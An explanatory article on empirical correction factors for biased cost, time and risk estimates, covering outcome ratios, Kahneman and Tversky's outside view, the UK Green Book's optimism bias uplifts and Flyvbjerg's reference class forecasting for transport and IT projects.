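# Empirical correction factors for biased safety and risk estimates

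## What a correction factor is and what it needs

People make mistakes when they estimate costs, completion times or the chance of an accident, and in several fields these mistakes have tended to go in the same direction for decades. Railways, for instance, go over budget far more often than they come in under it. A correction factor is a number, derived from such past errors, used to multiply or otherwise adjust a new estimate. Civil servants apply correction factors to the budgets of public works, and bank supervisors apply them to the losses that banks' own models predict. Structural engineers' safety factors are closely related. It is harder to say whether a similar method could work for AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk, because it depends on a record of outcomes.

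### From past errors to a factor

The analyst starts by listing old estimates and looking up what happened in each case. Dividing the outcome by the estimate gives the outcome ratio. A bridge budgeted at 50 million that cost 60 million has a ratio of 1.2. Any ratio above 1 means the estimate was too low. The analyst then picks one number to summarise all the ratios and multiplies the new estimate by it.

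Suppose the list holds five cases, with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4, and the new estimate is 100. The median ratio is 1.2, which gives a median forecast of 120. The mean is 1.4, so 140 is the better figure for someone who pays for many such projects and wants an accurate total. A budget of 1.5 times the estimate, here 150, would have been enough in four of the five past cases. Practitioners often state these factors as uplifts, which are percentages added to the estimate. The uplifts here are 20%, 40% and 50%.

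All three figures come from the same data, and the choice between them depends on what the number is for and on the worst case in the list. Without the project that came in at 2.4, the mean falls from 1.4 to 1.15, while the median falls only from 1.2 to 1.1. Five cases are too few to tell whether a 2.4 occurs one time in five or one time in fifty, and the mean depends heavily on that frequency.

Real lists can be much longer. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, gives average cost ratios of 1.96 for 243 dams, 1.40 for 264 rail projects and 1.24 for 869 roads, all net of inflation and measured from the final decision to invest. Benefit estimates err in the opposite direction. For the rail projects with benefit data, actual benefits averaged 0.66 of the forecast, so a correction factor for rail benefits would be well below 1.

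### Bias, scatter and margins

An average ratio of 1.4 describes a bias, meaning that the errors tend to go in one direction. Individual cases scatter around that average, some far above it and some below. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, uses the distinction between bias and scatter to test what causes the errors. He argues that if poor data and crude models were to blame, errors would fall on both sides of zero and average out near it. Rail projects instead overran their cost estimates by 44.7% on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 38.4 points. Bridges and tunnels had a smaller average overrun, 33.8%, but a larger standard deviation, 62.4 points. A factor of 1.34 would correct the average estimate for bridges and tunnels but leave the cost of any particular one nearly as hard to predict as before.

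Multiplying every estimate by the same factor can correct the average error, but it cannot reduce the relative spread. If the estimators in the five-case example had multiplied all their figures by 1.4, the ratios would have ranged from 0.64 to 1.71 and averaged exactly 1. The highest ratio would still have been 2.7 times the lowest, and three of the five estimates would have been too high.

A budget of 150 for the new project includes a protective margin, chosen so that money is left over most of the time. The figures of 120 and 140, by contrast, are estimates of the middle case and the average. The proper size of the margin depends on how much worse it is to run out than to leave funds idle. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, points out that many figures that organisations label "forecasts" are decisions of this kind, because the people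 who choose them are trying to minimise a loss that is larger for errors in one direction than in the other. Even an unbiased estimate may need a margin. Ratios of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 average 1.0 and call for no correction, but protection in four cases out of five still takes an extra 10%.

A single uplift can include both a correction for bias and a margin for protection. For a rail project with an initial estimate of £4 billion, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an uplift of £1.6 billion if investors accept an even chance of overrun, and £2.7 billion if they accept only a one-in-ten chance. In the larger uplift, £1.6 billion corrects the estimate and the remaining £1.1 billion gives investors extra protection against overrun.

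Managers have also made such adjustments without a table of ratios. Flyvbjerg recounts that NASA's engineers first estimated the cost of the Apollo programme at $10 billion, then raised it to $13 billion after the agency's leaders told them they were wrong to assume that everything would work. The leaders asked Congress for $20 billion, and Apollo came in on budget. Flyvbjerg credits the extra $7 billion, which NASA jokingly called the "administrator's discount". He may well be right, but the amount was a judgement, and one success cannot show whether $7 billion was the right amount or merely an amount that NASA managed to spend.

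### The inside view and the outside view

The case for looking at past ratios comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels sell. They argued that people rely on the first kind even when they have little of it, and that neglecting the second is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. They called the two habits of thought the "internal" and "external" approach. The psychologist Dan Lovallo recalls, in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, that he and Kahneman coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in about 1993. In a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, the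 two presented the idea to business readers and blamed managers' overoptimistic plans on the inside view.

Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, illustrates it with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox had already known this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, an outcome ratio of about 4. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke, and bases his argument on the general point that a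 well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

For combining the two views, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a calculation. A publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. Asked how often he could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better, he answers 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough stand-in for the correlation between his predictions and the actual sales. The corrected forecast keeps only that fraction of the distance between his guess and the average:

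4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

The corrected estimate would equal the guess if the correlation were 1 and the class average if it were 0. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) applies the same formula to a railway. A guess of $4 billion, a class average of $7 billion and a correlation of 0.6 give a corrected estimate of $5.2 billion.

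This correction is subtler than a flat factor, which treats every estimate in the class as equally unreliable. It multiplies the railway's estimate by 1.3, but it would have multiplied a guess of $6 billion by only 1.07, because that guess was closer to the average. A flat factor becomes usable with another of Kahneman and Tversky's suggestions, which is to predict the percentage overrun instead of the cost. The costs of new products in different technologies may not be comparable, but their overruns all reflect how realistic the planners were. Kahneman and Tversky added that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

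### Where the bias comes from

Some of the bias comes from omitted scenarios. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Kahneman and Tversky observed that each mishap may be unlikely while the chance of at least one is substantial, and that people do not intuitively combine the chances. Twenty independent mishaps with a probability of 5% each leave a 64% chance that something goes wrong. Many mishaps would never have been listed at all. Kahneman mentions divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies among the things that delayed his textbook. Past outcomes include the effects of such events, so a correction factor based on those outcomes allows for problems that nobody can identify in advance.

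Honest optimism adds to this, because planners imagine the project going well and believe it will. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it, which is hard to explain if the underestimates are deliberate. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) explains that the UK government uses "optimism bias" for the whole tendency to underestimate costs and time and overestimate benefits, whatever the cause, while Flyvbjerg reserves the phrase for innocent error.

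Another cause is strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of cost or risk to win approval. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why his profession's cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". In 2003 Flyvbjerg criticized Lovallo and Kahneman for underrating this motive. After long discussions, he and Kahneman agreed that both causes operate, and that deliberate distortion plays a larger part as the stakes and political pressure rise. Competition for funds worsens the underestimation whichever cause is at work, because the projects that look best on paper get approved, and these tend to have the largest underestimates.

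A list of outcome ratios does not show which cause produced them. The cause hardly affects how the correction factor is calculated, but it matters a good deal for whether the factor will keep working.

### Four conditions

A correction factor is reliable only if it is based on enough past cases and those cases are comparable to the new one. These requirements conflict. In Kahneman and Tversky's example of a publisher, all hardcover novels form a large but mixed class, while books by the same author form a more comparable but very small one. Estimators can also go wrong by relying too heavily on their own past projects. Flyvbjerg writes that when Hong Kong's MTR Corporation planned the territory's first high-speed railway, it relied on its own good record with urban and conventional lines instead of looking at high-speed lines elsewhere, and the project overran on both cost and time.

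A correction factor also requires observed outcomes. Economic forecasters have these because they learn the true figure every period. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives an example in which an averaged forecast's errors in consecutive periods have a correlation of about 0.54. Adding half of the last error to the new forecast corrects for this, and a correction of about that size often makes the averaged forecasts of US professionals more accurate too. Outcomes for large projects come slowly, and some are missing. The 40% of textbook teams that gave up have no completion time, so a factor calculated only from finished books would omit the worst cases and be too small.

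Probabilities are harder still, since a single event either happens or does not. The analyst has to compare many forecasts with the number of events that occur. If 200 forecasts of 1% imply two failures and six occur, the outcome ratio is 3. Now suppose experts put the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, and fifty years pass without one. They expected 0.05 events and saw none, so the ratio is zero, and applying it literally would reduce the next estimate to zero. But fifty years without a catastrophe had a 95% chance of occurring if the experts were right, and still about a 60% chance if the true risk was ten times higher, so the record is little help in telling an accurate estimate from a serious underestimate. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have the same problem, and correcting them requires counting less severe outcomes.

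The bias must also be stable. It has been for transport projects, where Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years, but it may not be elsewhere. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* warns that a standard statistical technique for removing systematic error from people's forecasts can make them worse when conditions change, because it corrects biases that no longer apply. If the estimators in the five-case example learned to allow for their own bias and estimated 140, a factor of 1.4 would raise that to 196. Giving recent errors more weight partly addresses this problem, but the correction then relies on fewer cases.

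Lastly, the estimators must not adjust to the correction. Park lists the worry that planners will become more optimistic because they know that someone will adjust their figures. A promoter who wants the final estimate to be 100 and knows that the reviewer will multiply by 1.4 can submit 71. The project still costs 140, so its outcome ratio is now almost 2 and the next factor has to be larger. Park also notes the opposite hazard, that managers spend a generous budget because it is there. Outcomes then rise to match the corrected estimate, and the factor appears to have been right.

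Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how serious this is. According to Park, Flyvbjerg held in 2006 that correction from past cases has little potential when political motives are the main cause of error, while Kahneman thought it would also reduce deliberate distortion, provided that independent agencies do the checking. Kahneman's position is the stronger one when the agency builds its figure from past outcomes alone. If the agency instead multiplies the promoter's estimate by a correction factor, the promoter still controls one of the two numbers being multiplied.

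## The UK Green Book's optimism bias percentages

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guidance on appraisal, which means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to meet a government objective. The current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, requires departments to follow it whenever they propose any significant public spending. They must also correct their estimates for optimism bias, and those without records of their own past errors can take a percentage from a Treasury table.

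The Treasury introduced this correction in 2003. Until then it had allowed for optimism indirectly, through the discount rate appraisers use to mark down future costs and benefits. In a statement printed in Hansard (2003), the government announced that it would cut the rate from 6% to 3.5% and introduce an explicit adjustment for optimism. The higher rate was a poor substitute for an explicit adjustment because it left the cost of immediate building work unchanged and made later costs look smaller. A bill of £100 million due in twenty years counts as £50 million today at 3.5% but only £31 million at 6%, so the higher rate favoured projects that put off their costs.

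### Fifty large projects

The percentages come from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the Treasury commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The consultants began with 80 projects from the previous twenty years and kept the 50 for which they could find enough information. Each had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices. They included the Jubilee Line Extension, the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the British Library and ten prisons.

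The consultants compared each project's actual cost with its estimate. They converted both figures to a single year's prices so that inflation would not count as an overrun, and excluded contingency allowances from the estimates where they could identify them. Capital costs exceeded the estimates by 38% on average, an outcome ratio of 1.38.

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate serves as the baseline. A British public project goes through a strategic outline case, an outline business case and a full business case before anyone signs the main contract. For the 39 conventionally procured projects, the consultants used one of the two earlier estimates and found an average overrun of 47%. The other 11 came under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), in which a private firm finances and builds a facility and the government pays to use it over many years. Their average overrun was 1%,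 but the comparison is not fair because the PFI baseline was the full business case, by which time officials know far more about a project. The consultants also counted only the government's extra capital payments, which leaves out any overrun that the private firm absorbed.

The median overrun for all the projects was 19%, half the mean, which suggests that a few very large overruns account for much of the average. Other studies of the period mostly found smaller figures. Mott MacDonald lists 283 government projects of at least £10 million that overran by an average of 19%, and a Treasury survey of 807 mostly smaller projects that found an average of 12% in 1994–95, down from 38% four years earlier. Only a set of projects averaging more than £100 million had a similar mean overrun, at 37%. The consultants could not fully reconcile these results with their own, and say they based their recommendations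 "prudently" on the higher figures because the aim was to prevent large overruns. The percentages therefore include some protective margin as well as a correction for bias.

### The table of percentages

HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias, first issued in 2003, gives an upper and a lower percentage for each type of project. Offices, prisons and general hospitals are standard buildings, and most new roads are standard civil engineering. A building or civil engineering project is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or unusually complex or difficult to build. "Equipment and development" covers manufactured equipment, software and information systems. The last column below shows the number of conventionally procured projects of each type in Mott MacDonald's list.

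| Project type | Capital cost, lower to upper | Construction time, lower to upper | Projects in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% | 14 |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% | 7 |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% | 3 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% | 13 |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% | 1 |
| Outsourcing | 0–41% (operating cost) | none | 1 |

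The name "upper bound" is misleading, because for the four kinds of construction the upper percentage for capital cost is the mean overrun that the consultants had recorded. They called it an upper bound because they believed that estimates had improved, and that the old average was now close to the highest overruns on recently completed projects. HM Treasury warns that overruns can exceed it and that projects at an earlier stage may need a larger adjustment. A department that adds 51% to the estimated cost of a specialist hospital has allowed only for the average past overrun on such buildings.

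The lower bound is a target for the uplift that should remain when the government signs the contract, provided that the project team has managed its risks well. The consultants set it by allowing for recent improvements in practice. The lower bounds for construction range from 2% to 6%, far below the average overrun of 21% that the consultants measured from contract award onwards.

Some of the percentages come from very few projects. The only conventional equipment project in the list is a ship lift at Faslane, the naval base in Scotland. Its category had a recorded overrun of 214%, which Mott MacDonald reduced to 200% for the table. Departments that buy software and have no data of their own therefore start from a figure that seems to be based on this one project. Mott MacDonald considered the result plausible from its wider experience of such projects, but observed that clients tended to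 abandon them once the overrun reached 150%. The 41% for outsourcing also comes from one contract, between the Inland Revenue and the computer services company EDS. The figure for standard civil engineering comes from three roads, and a major environmental problem on one project strongly influenced it.

### From 51% to 39% in five steps

The guidance sets out five steps and illustrates them with a specialist hospital that planners expect to cost £100 million. The appraiser first chooses the project type, here a non-standard building. If a building is only partly non-standard, the appraiser averages the uplifts for standard and non-standard buildings, weighted by value. If 40% of the cost were non-standard, the starting uplift would be 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 24%, or about 35%.

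The appraiser always applies the upper bound next, which raises the hospital's cost to £151 million, and then considers whether the project team has dealt with the causes of past overruns. The Treasury's tables divide the average overrun for each project type among causes such as poor contractors, disputes and changes in the law. For each cause, the appraiser chooses a mitigation factor between 0, if nobody has managed the risk, and 1, if the team has managed it completely. Multiplying this factor by the cause's share of the overrun gives the proportion of the uplift to remove for that cause.

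| Cause of past overruns | Share of the overrun | Mitigation factor | Removed | What the hospital's planners have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | Considered only firms that have delivered such a project |
| Design complexity | 3% | 1.0 | 3% | Chosen a proven design and hired its key designers |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% | Followed best practice, but more detail is needed |
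| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | 6% | Researched present and future demand |
| Site characteristics | 1% | 1.0 | 1% | Used a site surveyed in the last five years |

The last column but one adds up to 24.2%, which the guidance rounds to 24%. This is a share of the uplift, so the calculation is:

51% × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 39%

In the fourth step, the planners apply the new percentage to the capital cost, which lowers the forecast from £151 million to £139 million. Their precautions cost another £0.89 million, bringing the total to just under £140 million. The same method works for time. A construction period of 28 months becomes 39 months with the full uplift and a little over 36 after the reductions.

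The final step is to review the result and check the evidence for each reduction. The appraiser can repeat the calculation as plans develop. By contract award, the uplift should ideally have fallen to the lower bound of 4%, giving a cost of £104 million plus the team's spending on managing risks. The guidance suggests £7 million for that spending, which brings the total to £111 million. The planners should stop short of the lower bound if reaching it would cost more than the remaining risks.

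### Judging how well risks are managed

The starting percentage comes from past outcomes, but the reduction depends on someone's opinion of the project team. In the hospital example, an appraiser who took a more favourable view of the business case could raise its mitigation factor from 0.4 to 1.0, which would cut the forecast by a further £7 million without any change to the hospital itself.

HM Treasury advises that approval should normally go ahead if the remaining uplift is low, and that officials should withhold or qualify it if the uplift stays high. A team that wants its project approved therefore has a motive to give high mitigation factors. On several occasions, the consultants found evidence that project sponsors had similarly aimed for the cost figure that would win approval. Honest optimism can also inflate mitigation factors, since planners who underestimate the cost of a hospital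 may well overestimate how thoroughly they have dealt with its risks.

The shares in the table are also judgements rather than measurements. The consultants asked interviewees to divide each project's overrun among its causes after the event, then adjusted the answers, perhaps sensibly, for use in new appraisals. For non-standard buildings, interviewees attributed 35% of the capital overrun to an inadequate business case, but the guidance attributes 23% to it. The changes are larger for equipment projects, where the study found four causes, with 58% of the overrun due to the business case, while the guidance lists eleven causes, with 18% due to the business case.

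The consultants also did not test the arithmetic by scoring a set of projects in advance and checking whether those with 24% of their risks managed had 24% smaller overruns. There is reason to doubt that they would, because the 51% average comes from real projects, some of whose managers presumably hired experienced contractors and surveyed their sites. The average already includes the benefit of those precautions, so an appraiser who makes a full deduction for ordinary good practice counts it twice and ends up with an uplift that is too small.

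For these reasons the Treasury allows a reduction only where there is "clear and tangible evidence" of good management that someone independent has verified. It suggests the Gateway process, in which reviewers from outside the project team examine the project before each major commitment. Mott MacDonald would also have accepted an internal audit or a "semi-independent" body within the department, which is a weaker safeguard if the department wants the project. Independent reviewers can easily confirm that a site survey took place or that a contractor has built a similar hospital. They have much less evidence for judging whether a business case deserves a score of 0.4 or 0.7, because neither the study nor the guidance records how projects with such scores turned out.

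### Benefits and running costs

The consultants had also intended to measure errors in benefits and operating costs, but they lacked sufficient data. Some business cases didn't indicate the expected benefits, and most projects had never had a review that could show whether the benefits were achieved. The benefit shortfalls the consultants did record were often based on an interviewee's impression, so their average shortfall of 2% for conventional projects is weak evidence that benefit forecasts were accurate. They had operating cost information for only a few projects, and recommended a percentage for outsourcing alone.

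HM Treasury still told appraisers to consider optimism in these figures. Appraisers without other evidence were to calculate switching values, which show how far an estimate can move before the decision changes. Suppose a railway will cost £140 million after the uplift and bring benefits worth £200 million. It stops being worthwhile if benefits fall short by more than 30%. Without past outcomes, the appraiser can only estimate the likelihood of such a shortfall from another judgement by people who tend to be optimistic. A planner who knew only the consultants' 2% would think it unlikely, while one who knew that Flyvbjerg's rail projects had delivered about a third less than forecast would expect the railway's costs to exceed its benefits.

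### What the 2026 Green Book requires

In February 2026 the Treasury published a new edition of the Green Book, which is more than 40% shorter than the last, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). Appraisers must still correct for optimism bias at the start of an appraisal by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits.

Appraisers should base the correction on their own organisation's average past errors, or on those of similar public bodies. The generic percentages are for organisations that have no such evidence. The Treasury was already encouraging departments to collect this data in 2003. The consultants had found that officials tended to archive the records of finished projects haphazardly and did not review the results. Some departments now have their own guidance, including the Department for Transport, whose uplifts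 come from a much larger set of past projects.

For everyone else, the 2003 percentages still apply. The web page for HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* shows no update since its publication in April 2013, and the Treasury used the 66% figure for non-standard civil engineering in a worked example as recently as June 2026. All the projects behind that figure predate mid-2002. The percentages may now be too high if cost estimates have improved since then, as Park found, or too low if new kinds of project have brought new kinds of error. The Treasury cannot tell which without a new study of outcomes.

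The June example in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) does change the method of reducing the uplift. An infrastructure project called Spruce has an estimated cost of £100 million, to which the appraiser adds £66 million for optimism bias. The planners then identify a risk that would add £30 million to the cost if it happened, and they spend £10 million to prevent it. The appraiser subtracts the £30 million from the uplift, leaving £36 million, and adds the £10 million to the basic cost, making it £110 million. The total estimate for Spruce falls from £166 million to £146 million.

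The remaining £36 million goes into the business case as contingency, but the project team does not normally receive it, which avoids giving managers a generous budget. HM Treasury tells the organisation to use the figure to judge what reserves it may need.

Subtracting a sum of money is simpler than choosing mitigation factors, and it makes planners name the risk and estimate its cost. But the example gives no probability for the £30 million risk. The £66 million uplift represents an average overrun. If the risk had a 50% chance of happening, it would contribute only £15 million to that average, and the appraiser should have kept £51 million. The older method also limited how much of the uplift any one precaution could remove. The largest cause of overruns in non-standard civil engineering, an inadequate business case, had a share of 35%, so managing it perfectly would have taken £23 million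 off Spruce's uplift. The new example has no such limit. Planners who identify and prevent two more risks of the same size would have no uplift left, although much of it was there to pay for problems they had not thought of.

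## Reference class forecasting

About a year after the Treasury published its percentages, the Department for Transport obtained a record of past errors on transport projects. It hired Flyvbjerg, working with the consultancy COWI, to calculate uplifts from completed roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. His method, reference class forecasting, takes the outside view. The forecaster finds how far the costs of similar projects exceeded their estimates, then chooses an uplift that would have covered the overrun on a given share of them.

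### The method in four steps

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of past projects whose outcomes will be used to correct the new estimate. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) says the class must be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project, and should normally contain at least ten cases. Flyvbjerg started with 353 transport projects, rejected 85 for poor data, and kept the 252 of the rest that were in Europe or North America. He divided them into roads, rail, and fixed links (bridges and tunnels).

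In the second step, the forecaster builds the distribution of overruns by comparing each project's final cost with its budget at the decision to build, both in constant prices, and sorting the results from lowest to highest. Of Flyvbjerg's 46 rail projects, 40% had an overrun of 33% or less, and 80% had one of 57% or less.

Next, the client decides what chance of overrun is acceptable. Flyvbjerg suggests that an organisation paying for many projects can accept 50%, because savings on some will cover overruns on others. A client with a single project and no further funds should accept only 10% or 20%.

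The last step is to read the uplift off the distribution. For a metro with an estimated cost of £300 million, an even chance of overrun requires an uplift of 40%, or £420 million in total. A 20% chance requires 57%, or £471 million. (The 2004 guidance prints £504 million for this case, but that is the figure for a 10% chance.)

*From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first application, in October 2004. The promoter of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism bias, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which was reviewing the business case on behalf of a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the new rail uplifts to the base cost. It calculated that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even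 these figures might be too low, because the uplifts were for projects at the decision to build and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

Unlike the Treasury's method, reference class forecasting does not routinely reduce the uplift for good management. Flyvbjerg would allow a general reduction only when audits of finished projects show that overruns have fallen, and an exception for an individual project only when the evidence of better risk management is very strong. Otherwise, he warns, planners' judgement would bring back the optimism the uplift is meant to remove.

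### How the rail uplift changed

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, recalculated the distributions with a much larger database that includes Flyvbjerg's. RCF50 is its term for the overrun that 50% of the reference class did not exceed, and RCF80 is the equivalent for 80%.

| Project type | Projects in 2004 (British) | 50% and 80% uplifts, 2004 | Projects in 2020 (British) | RCF50 and RCF80, 2020 |
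|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 (3) | 40%, 57% | 355 (18) | 19%, 60% |
| Roads | 172 (128) | 15%, 32% | 977 (202) | 16%, 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 (4) | 23%, 55% | 117 (6) | 20%, 62% |

Suppose a railway has a base estimate of £500 million. With the 2004 figures, it would need £700 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £785 million for an 80% chance. With the 2020 figures, it would need £595 million and £800 million. The gap between the two budgets therefore grew from £85 million to £205 million.

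The roughly 300 additional projects, many of them from outside the regions Flyvbjerg had used, probably explain the lower median. The change in how contingency was treated cannot explain it, because that should have raised the median. In 2004 Flyvbjerg did not know how much contingency the original budgets contained, whereas the 2020 study used estimates without any, and removing contingency lowers the estimate and so increases the overrun.

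In the 2004 sample, eight of the 46 rail projects formed a separate cluster at the low end of the distribution, which Flyvbjerg thought was probably due to the small sample. Only about nine projects lay above the 80th percentile, so replacing a few projects could have moved it noticeably.

The larger class has weaknesses too. None of its rail projects is more recent than 2011, and only 18 are British. Those 18 have a median overrun of 12% and an RCF80 of 68%. For the same railway, these would give £560 million and £840 million. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 cases too few for a forecast, so it recommends the international figures.

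### IT projects and the long tail

The IT class is by far the largest, with 5,303 projects, but a single correction factor suits it least. Only about four in ten projects overran at all, so the median overrun is 0%, while the mean is 42%. A department that adds 42% to every IT estimate will give most projects money they do not need and still leave the worst ones far short.

The published figures show roughly how bad the worst ones are. Oxford Global Projects calculated the mean after leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of projects. Of those that remain, half had no overrun and another third overran by at most 50%, the RCF80. For the mean to reach 42%, the other sixth must have had an average overrun of at least:

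(42% − ⅓ × 50%) ÷ ⅙ ≈ 150%

This calculation omits the most extreme 5% of projects. The consultants excluded them because a few enormous overruns would make the uplifts very large, but a government that funds all the projects has to pay for those as well. If the worst five projects in every hundred cost ten times their estimates, they would add 45 percentage points to the mean overrun. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) calls it bad practice to use data without outliers, because cost overruns are "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme cases are fairly common. The 42% is therefore probably too low for a department that wants its total IT spending to match its forecasts.

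The median would be even worse for that purpose, since it implies no uplift. Flyvbjerg's advice to use the 50% level for a large set of projects works only if the median is close to the mean. For rail in 2020, the median overrun is 19% and the mean is 30%, so a government that added 19% to the budgets of many railways of similar size could expect to overspend by about 9%.

### Choosing the class

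IT projects also show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of reference class. The 171 British projects had a mean overrun of 9%, against 42% for the whole class, nearly two-thirds of which is North American. A British system estimated at £100 million would therefore need £109 million based on the British projects, or £142 million based on the whole class. The Department for Transport uses the international figure, even though the number of British projects is well above the minimum of 20.

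Planners can face the same choice over project type. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance put a guided bus on rubber wheels in the roads class, where the 50% uplift was 15%, and one on tracks in the rail class, where it was 40%. He had too few guided bus projects to test this decision and relied on judgement. A planner who can choose between two defensible classes may be tempted to pick the one with the lower uplift, which is a reason for the department to set the class in advance.

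With enough data, analysts can test whether two groups of projects belong in the same class. The 2020 study mainly used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the projects by overrun and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would easily explain. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if overruns in both groups followed the same distribution. The p-value for the cost overruns of bridges and tunnels was 0.40, so the consultants kept them in one class. For British and foreign railways, it was 0.85.

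A difference in average overrun between groups of projects can also disappear when analysts control for another variable. Projects expected to take ten years overran by 30% on average and those expected to take three years by 13%, which seemed to justify separate classes. But planned duration made no significant difference once the consultants accounted for project type.

A high p-value is poor evidence of similarity if one of the groups is small. The six British bridges and tunnels had a mean overrun of 60%, compared with 28% for the whole international class. The p-value for the difference was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the consultants recommended the international class. They had little choice with six cases, but such a small group could differ substantially from the rest without the test detecting it. A British bridge initially estimated at £100 million would have a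 corrected estimate of £128 million using the international class and £160 million using the British one, and there isn't enough data to tell which is better.

For roads, the rank-sum test found no significant difference between British and foreign costs, but three other tests found one. The consultants had data on 202 British roads, enough to form a separate class, and its RCF80 is 37% instead of 47%.

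Adding cases to a reference class doesn't help if they are of the wrong kind. Oxford Global Projects also had records of 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. Half of them had cost less than about £650,000, and most were maintenance or improvements to existing lines. Adding them to the 355 rail projects would have produced a class made up mostly of jobs that have little in common with a new railway, so the consultants left them out and recommended separate uplifts for rail work costing less than £7 million.

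A closely matched reference class can be useful if it contains enough cases. Oxford Global Projects cites a study of 56 construction projects in which Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes, from a whole sector down to a single company. The company's own projects gave the most accurate cost forecasts. However, Hong Kong's high-speed railway showed that a shared owner is not enough to make projects a close match.

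### Behavioural bias or scope change

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute overruns mainly to behavioural bias, which they take to include both honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui fiercely criticised this work. They put more weight on scope changes and other causes, such as complexity. They also objected to how Flyvbjerg's team measured overruns and chose its sample.

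Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that overruns should be measured from the budget at contract award, because an earlier baseline inflates them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they use the budget at the decision to build because they want to know whether the people who approved the project were well informed. Suppose a project has a budget of £100 million at the decision to build and £120 million at contract award, and finally costs £132 million. The outcome ratio is 1.32 from the first baseline and 1.10 from the second. Either ratio can serve as a correction factor if officials apply it to an estimate from the same stage. Multiplying the first budget by 1.10 would leave the project £22 million short.

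The critics also considered the original sample of 258 projects too small to represent all transport projects, and calculated that it should have had 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly answer that the necessary sample size hardly depends on the size of the population, just as an opinion poll needs as many respondents in Iceland as in the United States. But they also argue that any sample is large enough once its results are statistically significant, which is too low a standard for a correction factor. Significance can show that the average overrun is unlikely to be due to chance, but an analyst also needs to know whether the uplift should be 20% or 40%, a difference about as large as the change in the rail median between 2004 and 2020.

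Both sides agree that the sample is not representative, since it contains only projects with available data. Flyvbjerg's team believes overruns across all projects are higher than in the sample, because well-run projects have better records and managers of bad projects have reason to withhold their records.

The disagreement about causes is partly about what counts as a cause. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2004 that most transport projects change in scope between the first idea and completion. He argued that experienced planners should expect such changes, so scope changes don't explain why they set aside too little money. In his view, a larger design may be the immediate reason for an overrun, but bias explains why the estimate did not allow for it.

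If he is right, past overruns will predict new ones as long as planners keep the same habits and incentives. A team's assurance that its design is final then deserves little weight, since earlier teams presumably believed the same about theirs. If scope change is instead an independent cause, the right uplift depends on how firmly the client has settled the design, so a single figure will be too high for some projects and too low for others.

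Scope changes also mean that part of an overrun may have paid for additions to the project. Suppose planners estimate £100 million for a railway with ten stations, and the government builds one with twelve for £130 million, including £20 million for the two extra stations. The right correction factor for the next railway is 1.3 if its scope grows in the same way, but 1.1 if its design is fixed.

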